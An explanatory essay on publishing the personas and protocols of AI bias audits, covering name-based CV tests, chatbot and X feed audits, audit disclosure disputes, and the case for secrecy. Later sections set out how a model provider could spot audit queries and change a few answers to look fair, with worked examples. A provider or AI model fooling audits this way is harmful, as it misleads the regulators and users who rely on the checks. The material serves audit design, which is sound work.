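# Publishing the Test Personas and Protocols of AI Bias Audits

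## What a persona-based bias audit is and what could be published

A bias audit tests whether a system treats people differently because of a trait such as race, gender or age. The system may be an AI model that screens job applications, a chatbot that gives health advice, or a program that chooses which posts each user of a social network sees. Outsiders can rarely inspect such systems, so many auditors use personas, which are invented people or accounts with stated traits. In the simplest design, the auditor submits two personas that differ in only one trait and compares the system's responses.

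A persona is text, and so is the protocol, which is everything else needed to run the test (prompts, settings, number of runs, the measure and the analysis code). An auditor can publish all, some or none of this. One position is to publish everything so that anyone can check the result, and another is to keep the tests secret so that companies can't tune their systems to them. A compromise would be to publish the rules but withhold the test items or release them later. Test items are the concrete inputs, such as one CV with one name for one job.

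### From matched CVs to algorithms

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces persona-based auditing to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed discrimination in their own communities. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which people posed as home seekers. By then, researchers in Britain were testing employers by mailing them job applications from fictitious people.

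In the best-known study of that kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly gave each CV either a very white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a very African-American-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. CVs with white-sounding names got about one callback for every ten sent, and those with African-American-sounding names got about one for every fifteen. Because the names were assigned at random, they must explain the gap, though a name may signal other things besides race.

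They chose those names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, picking the ones whose frequency differed most by race. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, what race they would guess. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as African-American names, even though they were distinctive in the birth records. The remaining names are listed in an appendix, which auditors of AI models still use.

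A test of this kind covers one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, even though considerable further discrimination happens after the callback. An audit of CV-screening software likewise measures what the software does but not what the recruiter does next.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They argued that reading the code would not be enough, because no line will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and bad behaviour may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data. They also noted that the earlier housing tests estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one named company, which can be expected to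 resist.

### Three routes for a persona

The audit design that most closely follows the 2004 study puts the trait in a document that the system judges. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager, gave each one a real job posting with an invented candidate, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. They presented every candidate twice, once under a distinctively Black name and once under a distinctively white name, with the same education and work history. This is a paired test, which compares two items that differ only in the trait under study. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses a similarly simple design. Its versions of a CV differ only in the applicant's full name, and its 320 first names are spread evenly over eight combinations of race and gender.

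A persona definition, the full specification of a persona, can include much more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs. Each version had a name and title, pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and descriptive wording, with adjectives like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested estimated a higher average salary for the male version, by roughly 1 to 3 percent, but much of the gap came from the wording. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Someone who knew only that the study compared male and female CVs would attribute the whole gap to the name.

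In a chatbot audit, the persona is the user. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, opened each message with a self-description, such as "I'm a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background", and then asked one of four questions about quitting smoking. They collected 2,880 responses, using twelve personas, four questions, six models, two conditions (with and without a corrective instruction) and five repeats. Without the corrective instruction, every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. This may not be a fault, since US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. The gap also can't be attributed to age alone, because the personas differ in smoking history and occupation too, and Yousefi and colleagues describe their results as differences between scenarios.

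People don't often tell a chatbot their race or gender, so it matters how an audit conveys the trait. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) classifies the methods auditors have used, which range from a first-person sentence to rows of survey data to real chat logs. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying the same traits to seven models, across 24 combinations of task and trait. The personas got significantly different answers in 20 of the 24 when the user stated the trait outright, in 9 when the only clue was an earlier conversation by a real person with that trait, and in 1 when the clue was a name in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). An audit that reports only "We tested Black and white users", without saying how it conveyed race, therefore can't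 be repeated or judged.

A social media feed responds to an account over days or weeks, rather than to a single document or question. To audit one, a researcher needs a sock puppet, which is an account that poses as an ordinary user but is run by a researcher or a program. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used sock puppets in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* to build online profiles that looked like those of members of a particular demographic group. Sandvig and colleagues thought sock puppets gave researchers a great deal of control but carried some legal risk.

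### The selection-rate gap

For yes-or-no decisions the standard measure is the selection-rate gap, or demographic parity gap. It is the share of one group that receives the favourable outcome minus the share of the other:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{favourable outcomes in group A}}{\text{test items in group A}} - \frac{\text{favourable outcomes in group B}}{\text{test items in group B}}$$

Suppose an auditor takes 100 CVs and submits each of them to a screening program twice, once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one. (The numbers are invented.)

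| Which version goes forward | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Only the white-named version | 14 |
| Only the Black-named version | 6 |
| Neither | 50 |

The white-named versions succeed 44 times out of 100 and the Black-named versions 36 times, so the gap is 8 percentage points. The 80 CVs on which the program made the same decision twice cancel out, and all the evidence sits in the other 20, which split 14 to 6. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, asks whether a split like that could be luck:

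$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|14-6|-1)^2}{14+6} = 2.45$$

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 3.84, which this audit does not reach. A program with no bias would produce a split at least this uneven about 12 percent of the time. With 1,000 CVs and the same proportions, the statistic would be about 31, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Readers can therefore learn very little from a published gap without the number of pairs it is based on.

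Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs per model, enough to detect gaps far smaller than 8 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. Each of the thirteen newer models either showed no detectable gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Results like these apply only to the model version tested, so the protocol has to specify that version.

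### One audit in full: fourteen personas on X

Older and younger users of the social network X presumably see different posts. X may be responding to their age or to differences in what they click on. Comparing real users can't separate these explanations, and neither can using a sock puppet whose script changes along with its age. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) set out to keep behaviour constant and change only the information visible to X.

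They began with 14 personas. Each had an age, gender, location, race and education, which the team sampled mostly from US Census figures. Each also had one of nine political types from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, ranging from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left". The team used a template to turn these traits into a paragraph instructing GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being that person.

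Each persona then got 80 accounts, for a planned total of 1,120. Twenty of the 80 showed X the persona's own traits, twenty showed a different location, twenty a different age and twenty a different gender. The accounts signalled location through their internet address, age through the birth date on the registration form, and gender through the display name. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same across all four groups. For example, the first persona is a man in Arizona, aged between 30 and 49, on the moderate right. In the accounts with a different age, the birth date given to X put him over 65, but the program behind the account still reacted to posts as the younger man.

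The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, four times on the For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four times on the Following feed, which shows the newest posts first. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The team logged over 200,000 posts shown to the accounts.

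The quantity they wanted to estimate is

$$\text{effect of the signal} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ when X sees } s_1 \text{, under behaviour } \pi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ when X sees } s_0 \text{, under behaviour } \pi\,]$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two values of the signal, such as birth dates that imply ages of 35 and 70. $Y$ is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over everything that might happen to such an account. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the account's behaviour, which the audit is designed to keep the same in both terms. In a comparison of real users, the two terms would have different $\pi$. Accounts with the same $\pi$ follow the same rule for reacting to posts, but they will click on different things if X shows them different posts. That difference in clicks counts as part of X's response.

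The For You feed contained 39 percent more toxic posts than the Following feed (from a low base of 3.9 percent of posts), 32 percent more polarising posts and 23 percent more right-leaning posts, with no clear change in left-leaning posts. Toxic posts increased by 80 percent for left-leaning personas but did not detectably increase for right-leaning ones. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures measure the effect of switching feeds and can't isolate the effect of ranking.

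The first analysis of signals pooled all 14 personas and estimated how age, gender and location affected six types of content. The outcome was each type's share of posts in For You minus its share in Following. Of the 18 estimated effects, two passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. An auditor who stopped there would probably have reported that none of the three signals affected what X recommended.

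The persona-by-persona analysis, by contrast, rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona, and did so for all six types of content. The effects seem to have cancelled out in the average. If an older birth date adds two points of toxic posts to one persona's feed and takes two points away from another's, the average effect is zero even though X has treated both personas differently because of age. Left-leaning content is the clearest case, since none of its three pooled effects was significant but seven of its persona-level effects were.

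This evidence supports the claim that some differences exist, but it is much weaker on which ones. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would give about 13, so we cannot say with confidence that X treated any particular persona worse. Morosini and colleagues call the analysis of individual effects exploratory. The sample was also smaller than the 1,120 accounts given in the abstract. Verification failures at registration stopped about a quarter of them, and 826 ran, a figure given only in an appendix. That left about 15 accounts for each combination of persona and condition instead of the planned 20. All of the accounts were new, and the study ran during an unusual month for politics.

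### What there was to publish

An audit like this produces many separate items that the auditors could publish or keep private. Morosini and colleagues included most of them in their paper.

| Item | What it was in the X audit | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona traits | Age bracket, gender, state, race, education and political type of each persona | Yes, without cities or exact ages |
| Persona prompt | The paragraph that told GPT-4o whom to imagine, with Pew's description of each political type | Yes, as a template |
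| Sampling weights | How likely each trait was in the draw | Yes for age, gender and race; a pointer to Census and Pew tables for education and politics |
| Changed signals | The state, age bracket or gender that replaced the original | Yes |
| Account identities | Display names, birth dates, user names | No, only the prompt that generated the names |
| Behaviour rules | The four actions, and a nudge to react to at least one post in five | Yes, with the full prompts |
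| Run settings | Model, dates, session times, accounts planned and deployed | Yes |
| Labelling prompts | Instructions by which a second model sorted posts into political and polarising ones | Yes, without the worked examples that went with them |
| Metrics and thresholds | The formulas, the regressions, the cut-off for "toxic" | Yes |
| Raw logs | Every post shown, every action, GPT-4o's stated reasons | No |
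| Analysis code | The programs that turned logs into results | No |

The version of the algorithm that was running is missing because nobody outside X could supply it, so the dates have to substitute for it.

In the table of changed signals, the twelfth persona's location changes from California to California. The team routed each account through an internet address in its assigned state, so X would have seen a Californian address either way, and the location test appears to have tested nothing for that persona. This affects only one of 14 comparisons and does not invalidate the study, but readers could not have noticed it without the table.

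### What, to whom, when and by whom

Auditors thus face several questions about publishing, and the first is which items to publish. A template with blanks reveals much less than the finished test items. Yousefi and colleagues printed all twelve self-descriptions word for word, along with their four questions, and released the responses and the analysis code, so anyone can give exactly the same test to any chatbot. Enough of the X audit is public for a reader to build something very like it, but the actual accounts, with their names and birth dates, are not public.

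Auditors can also choose who sees the material. They can share it with the public, other researchers, a regulator, a court, or only the audited company, or they can keep it to themselves. Anything they publish is also available to the audited company. Sandvig and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale under which companies would deposit their algorithms with trusted experts, who could examine them without making them public. Auditors could deposit personas in the same way.

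The timing of publication matters more for some audits than for others. Morosini and colleagues ran their accounts in November 2024 and published in July 2026. If the account names had come out during the run, X could have suspended the accounts, which the team had already tried to avoid by staggering registrations and imitating the pace of human browsing. Once the run was over, there was little reason to keep those names secret. A list of names for CV tests, however, stays useful for as long as the names keep the same associations, so an auditor who plans to reuse it has a continuing reason to withhold it.

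The answer also depends on who runs the test. An independent auditor can keep personas from the company, but a company that tests itself knows them from the start, so the open question there is whether anyone else gets to see what it tested. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could test algorithm changes on populations of synthetic users before releasing them, and that regulators could run standard sets of such users to check compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, likewise lists the sock-puppet audit among six methods for regulatory inspections. A regulator with a standard set would want to use the same personas on every company and in every year so that the results are comparable, but each reuse makes advance knowledge of them more useful to the companies under inspection.

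## The case for publishing everything

People who want auditors to publish everything start from the fact that a bias audit measures how a system treats personas the auditor invented. A screening program may favour one set of invented applicants over another by 5 points, but whether that amounts to racial bias depends on what else differs between the two sets, which readers can check only if they have the persona definitions. If the auditor withholds them, readers who had no reason to trust the company must trust the auditor instead.

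### What a name signals

Americans infer education, income and citizenship from a name, as well as race. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran three surveys in 2021 in which 4,026 US residents guessed all four from names drawn at random from a list of 600, each a first name with a surname. Respondents thought that people with the Black and Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with the white names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. They often got race wrong too, identifying it correctly 85 percent of the time for names from their own group and 71 percent of the time for names from other groups.

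A name can also suggest age, since names go out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from the birth certificates of people who are now around fifty. An auditor who took white names from one generation and Black names from another could not separate the effect of race from the effect of age.

Suppose two auditors test the same CV-screening program, each with a different list of names. (The numbers are invented.) The first reports a gap of 7 percentage points in favour of white-named applicants, and the second reports 3. Suppose also that the program reacts to race and, separately, to how educated a name makes the applicant seem. Then

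$$\text{gap} = r + c \times d$$

Here $d$ is how much more educated the white names seem than the Black names, on a four-step scale from high school to PhD like the one in the surveys. The number of points that each step is worth is $c$, and $r$ is the gap that would remain if both sets of names seemed equally educated. In the first auditor's list the white names seem half a step more educated, so $d = 0.5$. The second auditor matched the names more closely, and $d = 0.1$. That gives two equations:

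$$7 = r + 0.5c \qquad\qquad 3 = r + 0.1c$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $4 = 0.4c$, so $c = 10$ and $r = 2$. The two audits agree, because the program has a race gap of 2 points and a strong response to apparent education, which the first list happened to trigger more. Readers can work this out if they have both lists and the survey data, but with only the 7 and the 3 they will probably suspect that one of the auditors made a mistake.

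Real audits are messier, because sampling error alone could produce a 7 and a 3, and the program may not respond to names as survey respondents do. The published set draws mostly on ten first names for each of four racial groups, so an auditor's names may not be in it. 2 also may not be the right answer. If the program rejects an applicant because her name sounds both Black and poor, she has still lost the job, and Crabtree and colleagues accept that class may be part of how racial discrimination works. Readers can debate this only if they know the names.

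There is some evidence that the exact names matter less than this example suggests. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on requests for medical, salary and legal advice, using 14.8 million prompts in all. In some prompts, the cue to the user's demographic group was a name from one of three published lists, which had few names in common. In others, it was African American dialect, an earlier conversation by a real user, or a plain statement of race and gender. The team measured how far the cue changed the answer to each prompt, then checked whether different cues changed the answers to the same prompts in the same way. The effects of the three name lists correlated almost perfectly, at about 0.99.

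The agreement between lists may mostly reflect the effect of giving a model any name at all, since results for Black names and white names also correlated with each other at about 0.99. This makes it weak evidence that one list is as good as another, as an opponent of full release might argue. The names also produced little or no average racial gap, which made it easy for the lists to agree. Each list had fifty names for every combination of race and gender, enough for the oddities of individual names to average out. Shorter lists offer less protection. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* used only four names per combination, so it matters more that the paper disclosed how the names were checked. The researchers showed 31 candidate names to 100 Americans and used 24, each of which at least 80 percent of the raters had placed correctly.

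Changing the kind of cue made a much bigger difference. The average correlation was about 0.66 between two kinds of cue for the same group, such as a Black-sounding name and Black dialect, and about 0.98 between the same kind of cue for two different groups. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some cues and to do the opposite with others. So the evidence strongly supports publishing how an audit conveyed the trait, but gives rather less support to publishing every name on a long list.

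### What 63 persona studies left out

Researchers often omit even the basic facts about their personas. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers that leading AI and language-technology conferences published between January 2023 and April 2025. All of them ran experiments in which language models worked with personas. The reviewers sorted the personas into five types:

- "I am" personas, in which the user describes themselves: "I am a woman. I have 2 kids."
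- "You are" personas, which instruct the model to play somebody, such as a person from New York City.
- Preferences, such as a love of Disney World.
- Real conversations, from which the model has to work out who the user is.
- Survey responses, which give the model a row of data about one person, such as an age of 73 and a score for openness.

A reader who doesn't know whether a bias audit used "I am" or "You are" prompts may easily misread its result. If a user writes "I am a Black woman" and gets worse advice, the model has treated a user badly. If the auditor instead tells the model "You are a Black woman" and it then does badly at a maths problem, it has produced an insulting impression of someone. People call both bias, but only the "I am" test resembles what happens to a customer. Batzner and colleagues found the "You are" form particularly common in studies of fairness and bias.

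The reviewers turned the questions they had asked of each paper into a checklist for future authors. It has six parts.

| Part | What authors should state | What the 63 papers did |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task, the ability under test and the domain | 44% were mainly about personalisation in general; 16% addressed a specific domain |
| Population | Whom the personas stand for, with which traits and in which format | 43% aimed at an unspecified general population; about half mentioned no demographic trait in the main text |
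| Data source | Where the personas came from and how the authors built them | 33% reused an existing set unchanged and 16% made minor changes to one |
| Ecological validity | Whether the personas resemble real users and the test resembles real use | 35% discussed representativeness; 60% used artificial settings unlike real use |
| Reproducibility | Where to find the code, the complete personas and adequate instructions | 70% linked to code, but some repositories held only sample personas or incomplete scripts |
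| Generalisability | Comparisons with other groups and methods; funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own standpoint | Comparisons between social groups were uncommon; no paper had a statement of the authors' standpoint |

An auditor of CV-screening software would name the job and the decision in the application entry, such as whether to interview the applicant. Under population, the auditor would say which applicants the personas represent, such as graduates in one city or everyone who applies for warehouse work. The data source might be birth records or a published name set. Under ecological validity, the auditor would address whether employers really ask a model for a one-word answer about one CV at a time. For reproducibility, the auditor would supply every CV and prompt, and under generalisability would say who paid for the audit and which groups the test left out.

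The reproducibility entry bears most directly on publication. Because of gaps in the documentation, Batzner and colleagues assessed the papers in their review instead of comparing the persona sets directly. They recommend that authors who generate personas with a language model release the complete set, rather than only a prompt and a few examples. A model given the same prompt twice will usually invent different people.

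These figures describe a general research habit more than bias audits in particular. Only 18 percent of the papers, about eleven, were mainly about bias or fairness, and a search for the word "persona" would miss a CV audit described only in terms of names. The reviewers also don't call for complete openness. They warn that persona sets could help someone manipulate or profile people, and they mention access controls and ethical guidelines.

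### Checking the auditors

Working auditors publish much less than academics do. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing.

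In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of audit results. Forty-two percent supported full release of the code, methodology and outcomes, while 39 percent wanted only the key metrics released. Full publication was therefore a minority position, even in a sample with many more researchers and campaigners than auditors. The paper itself recommends only that the law require disclosure of "key components" of audit findings for peer review. Publishing did not seem to damage anyone's reputation. When asked to name the best auditors in the field, respondents tended to name people who had published their methods and results, although they would have found unpublished audits hard to judge.

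Auditors need checking partly because the company under audit often chooses and pays them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents from other kinds of audit in which being chosen or paid by the client compromised the auditor, and the client decided whether to share or conceal the findings. Publishing the personas and code would not expose such a conflict of interest. To cover it, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report include a structured "audit card" stating who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. The auditors would also explain their main choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

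To measure how much of this auditors already disclose, the team scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, giving each item 0 for no disclosure, 1 for minimal and 2 for full. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Just three reports gave any detail on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline. No report stated when its results would go out of date. That omission would be serious in a bias audit, since a gap in one model may be absent from newer ones, as in Gao and colleagues' study. The scores measure only disclosure, so a poor audit could score well if it was fully reported. Existing rules do little to correct these omissions. Of 21 governance frameworks the team examined, eight called for disclosure about selection and payment, and two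 about access and resources.

Public reports let outsiders check auditors without waiting for a certification board, as Gerchick and colleagues (2025) did with bias audits produced under New York City's hiring law. Regulators could instead check auditors without publishing anything. Raji, who co-wrote the survey, has proposed a board that would certify auditors and set standards for their work, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes. Respondents to the survey, however, ranked accreditation among their lowest priorities.

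### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited assessment "a representative use case" (HireVue, 2021).

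ORCAA had been more guarded in its report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). It wrote that the audit was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms", and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. The audit covered ready-made assessments for early-career applicants but not the custom ones HireVue builds for clients. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which of the agreed improvements it had made.

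Anyone could download this report, but only after agreeing not to share it. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thought that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. In an article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, he wrote that he would have quoted the relevant passages if the agreement had allowed it. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed the charge in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. O'Neil could have said which of them was right, but she declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021). HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent, because the report was publicly available.

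The evidence was public in a sense, because anyone who accepted the terms could read it. But they couldn't show it to anyone else, so most people had to choose between Engler's summary and HireVue's.

By April 2022, the full report was available for download, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), and anyone can now read it on HireVue's website. It supports Engler's claim that the audit was narrow in scope. Engler also wrote that the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations of HireVue's algorithms, but the published text contains no such proposal. The closest it comes is a remark that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case. Restricting access to the report had made it harder to correct Engler as well as HireVue.

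Even the unrestricted report gives readers little evidence for testing its main finding. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside HireVue and reviewed the company's documentation, but it did not run a persona test. According to the report, HireVue checks for bias by dividing the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest. In a large enough sample, it treats a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant problem. ORCAA reported no ratio for any actual assessment, so readers can't tell whether the ratios were close to 0.8 or 1. A program that passes 44 percent of white applicants and 36 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.82, which is above the threshold despite a gap of 8 percentage points.

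Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, also by Engler, contrasts this with an audit of pymetrics, another hiring-software company. Researchers from Northeastern University examined seven of its models without telling pymetrics in advance what they would do, and they kept the right to report publicly. But the company's code and data stayed confidential, and the researchers gave no bias statistics for the finished models. Critics of this audit, unlike Engler, could cite a published paper. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, other researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics was marketing the study as a third-party audit when it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

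### The company's right to see the test

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's tests of job candidates. Part of the complaint, according to Jenny Yang's summary for a committee of the US House of Representatives, was that candidates could not evaluate or meaningfully challenge the results. A company whose product is audited for bias should also be able to challenge the results. It can lose customers or be sued over a finding of bias, so it should be able to see what the auditor did and point out any mistakes.

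When an audit's personas and protocol are published, a company can sometimes find a flaw in the test, or at least a debatable choice. Using Yousefi and colleagues' published personas, a company could reply that the drugs its chatbot mentioned less often to teenagers lack US approval for that age group. X could point out that the location test compared California with California. Because Tonneau and colleagues released their code and data, OpenAI could answer a charge of racial bias in GPT-5.2's legal advice by running the same questions with a different cue. Without the test, a company can only deny the charge, and the public has heard many denials from companies that turned out to be at fault.

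On its own, this argument supports showing the test to the company but not publishing it. The reason to publish it is that outsiders also need to judge the company's reply. If only the auditor and the company have the personas, nobody else can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, and the dispute becomes as hard to follow as the one between Engler and HireVue.

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. An auditor who publishes the test together with the finding lets the company respond without letting it edit the audit. The standards for hiring audits that Engler proposes in the Brookings paper would forbid auditors to disclose details of their investigation to the audited company. Companies could still contest a finding under that rule if auditors released the details after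 the audit.

### What full release costs a small auditor

Documentation takes time, and small auditors have little of it. Staufer and colleagues concede that audit cards may burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, auditors already ranked the cost of an audit among their two biggest obstacles. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue for more disclosure by companies that supply or use AI models, but want rules that spare the smaller ones. They add that transparency can do harm if it reveals sensitive information or demands more effort than its benefits justify.

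For a persona test, though, much of the material exists before the test begins, because the auditor needs the persona definitions, prompts and settings to run it. Uploading those files takes very little effort. Explaining them takes much more, because the auditor has to write down why it chose those names, list its assumptions, and tidy the code until a stranger can run it. A rule could therefore require the files from every auditor and the full explanation only from larger ones. The files would be harder to understand without the explanation, but readers could at least see which names the auditor used.

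Small auditors also gain from what others publish. Crabtree and colleagues have already run three surveys, and anyone can download all 44,170 judgements or use the team's free software to choose names. An auditor starting from nothing would have to recruit raters before testing any system. About half of the papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed used an existing persona set with few changes or none. A flaw in a popular set will spread to every study that borrows it, but many more people can notice the flaw.

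The law could also shift some of the cost from auditors to the companies they audit. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, suggested to VentureBeat that companies should have to disclose audit reports the way listed companies publish their accounts. HireVue's eight pages would have met such a requirement. A rule that also covered personas and code would need to specify who prepares them for release and who pays for the work.

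## The case for keeping the tests secret

The arguments for publication depend on the audited company treating the auditor's personas as it treats everyone else. A company that has the personas in advance can instead adjust its system until those particular applicants get equal results, and the audit will then measure how well the company prepared. This can also happen without bad faith. Published test items end up on the internet, developers train models on much of the internet, and a model may handle items from its training data unusually well.

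A company has to change very few answers to hide a gap between two groups. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum as the part of the gap the company needs to hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 personas, 200 per group, a company can hide one percentage point by changing two answers. In the earlier example of 100 CVs, each submitted under two names, changing eight answers would bring the 8-point gap to zero.

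Once companies know that auditors reuse the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, an equal result for Emily and Lakisha is good evidence that a system treats people with those names equally, but much weaker evidence that it does the same for people called Claire and Imani.

### If the company knows the expected answers

An auditor who suspects that a company is lying needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. For a CV-screening program, this reference might be a set of applications that independent recruiters have already sorted into yes and no. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference the auditor's prior. The auditor then runs two checks. The company looks fair if it selects both groups at the same rate, and honest if its answers are close enough to the reference.

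Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all answer patterns that are fair, where a pattern for ten personas is a list of ten yeses and noes. Let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the set of all patterns that the auditor would find plausible. The paper makes two assumptions about them. The honest answers belong to $\mathcal{H}_a$, so the auditor never accuses an honest company of lying. And at least one pattern belongs to both sets, because otherwise the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking it anything:

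$$\mathcal{H}_a \cap \mathcal{F} \neq \varnothing$$

A company that knows $\mathcal{H}_a$ can always appear both fair and honest (Theorem 3.2 of the paper). Such a company also knows $\mathcal{F}$, because the auditor's definition of fairness is public, so it can work out which patterns belong to both sets. There is at least one, and the company passes both checks if it returns it.

The theorem concerns what a company could do in a deliberate worst case, where it is willing to lie, can tell the auditor's queries from those of customers, and receives all of the auditor's queries before it answers any. The theorem also supports a narrower kind of secrecy than its use in this debate might suggest, because the company in the model sees every persona and only the reference is hidden from it. An auditor could publish every CV in the test without losing this protection, as long as nobody outside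 knew which applicants the recruiters had picked.

### An example with ten personas

Suppose an auditor tests a screening program on five personas from group A and five from group B. The program really selects four from A and two from B. The auditor's reference selects three from each, and it differs from the program's true answers only on personas A4 and B3.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
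|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's true answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Auditor's reference | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The auditor has to allow two disagreements with the reference, because a company that told the truth would have two. That company would pass the honesty check but fail the fairness check with a gap of 40 percentage points.

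Now suppose the company wants to hide the gap but doesn't know the reference. It changes one of the four yeses in group A to a no and one of the three nos in group B to a yes. Each of the twelve combinations gives three selections per group and a gap of zero. Changing A4 or B3 removes a disagreement with the reference, while changing A1, A2, A3, B4 or B5 adds one.

| Answers the company changes | Cases | Disagreements with the reference | Outcome |
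|---|---|---|---|
| A4 and B3 | 1 | 0 | Passes |
| A4, and B4 or B5 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| A1, A2 or A3, and B3 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| A1, A2 or A3, and B4 or B5 | 6 | 4 | Auditor detects it |

If the company chooses at random, the auditor catches it in 6 of the 12 cases. If the company knows the reference, it changes A4 and B3, and the auditor never catches it. Its answers then match the reference perfectly, so it looks more honest than a company that tells the truth.

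Half is probably too optimistic for the auditor, since a real company could do better than choosing at random. The reference and the program are most likely to differ on borderline applicants, and the company knows which applicants were borderline for its program.

### How much a private reference catches

For longer tests, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derived the probability $P$ that the auditor catches a company that doesn't know the reference and makes the smallest change that equalises the rates. They treat each set of $n$ answers as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. The auditor's tolerance $\tau$ is the greatest distance from the reference that still counts as plausible, and $\delta$ is the distance from the reference to the nearest fair answers. Write $r$ for the ratio $\delta/\tau$. If every plausible system is equally likely to be the company's true one, then

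$$P = 1 - \frac{r\,(1-r^2)^{(n-1)/2} + \int_0^{\arccos r} \sin^n t \, dt}{\int_0^{\pi/2} \sin^n t \, dt}$$

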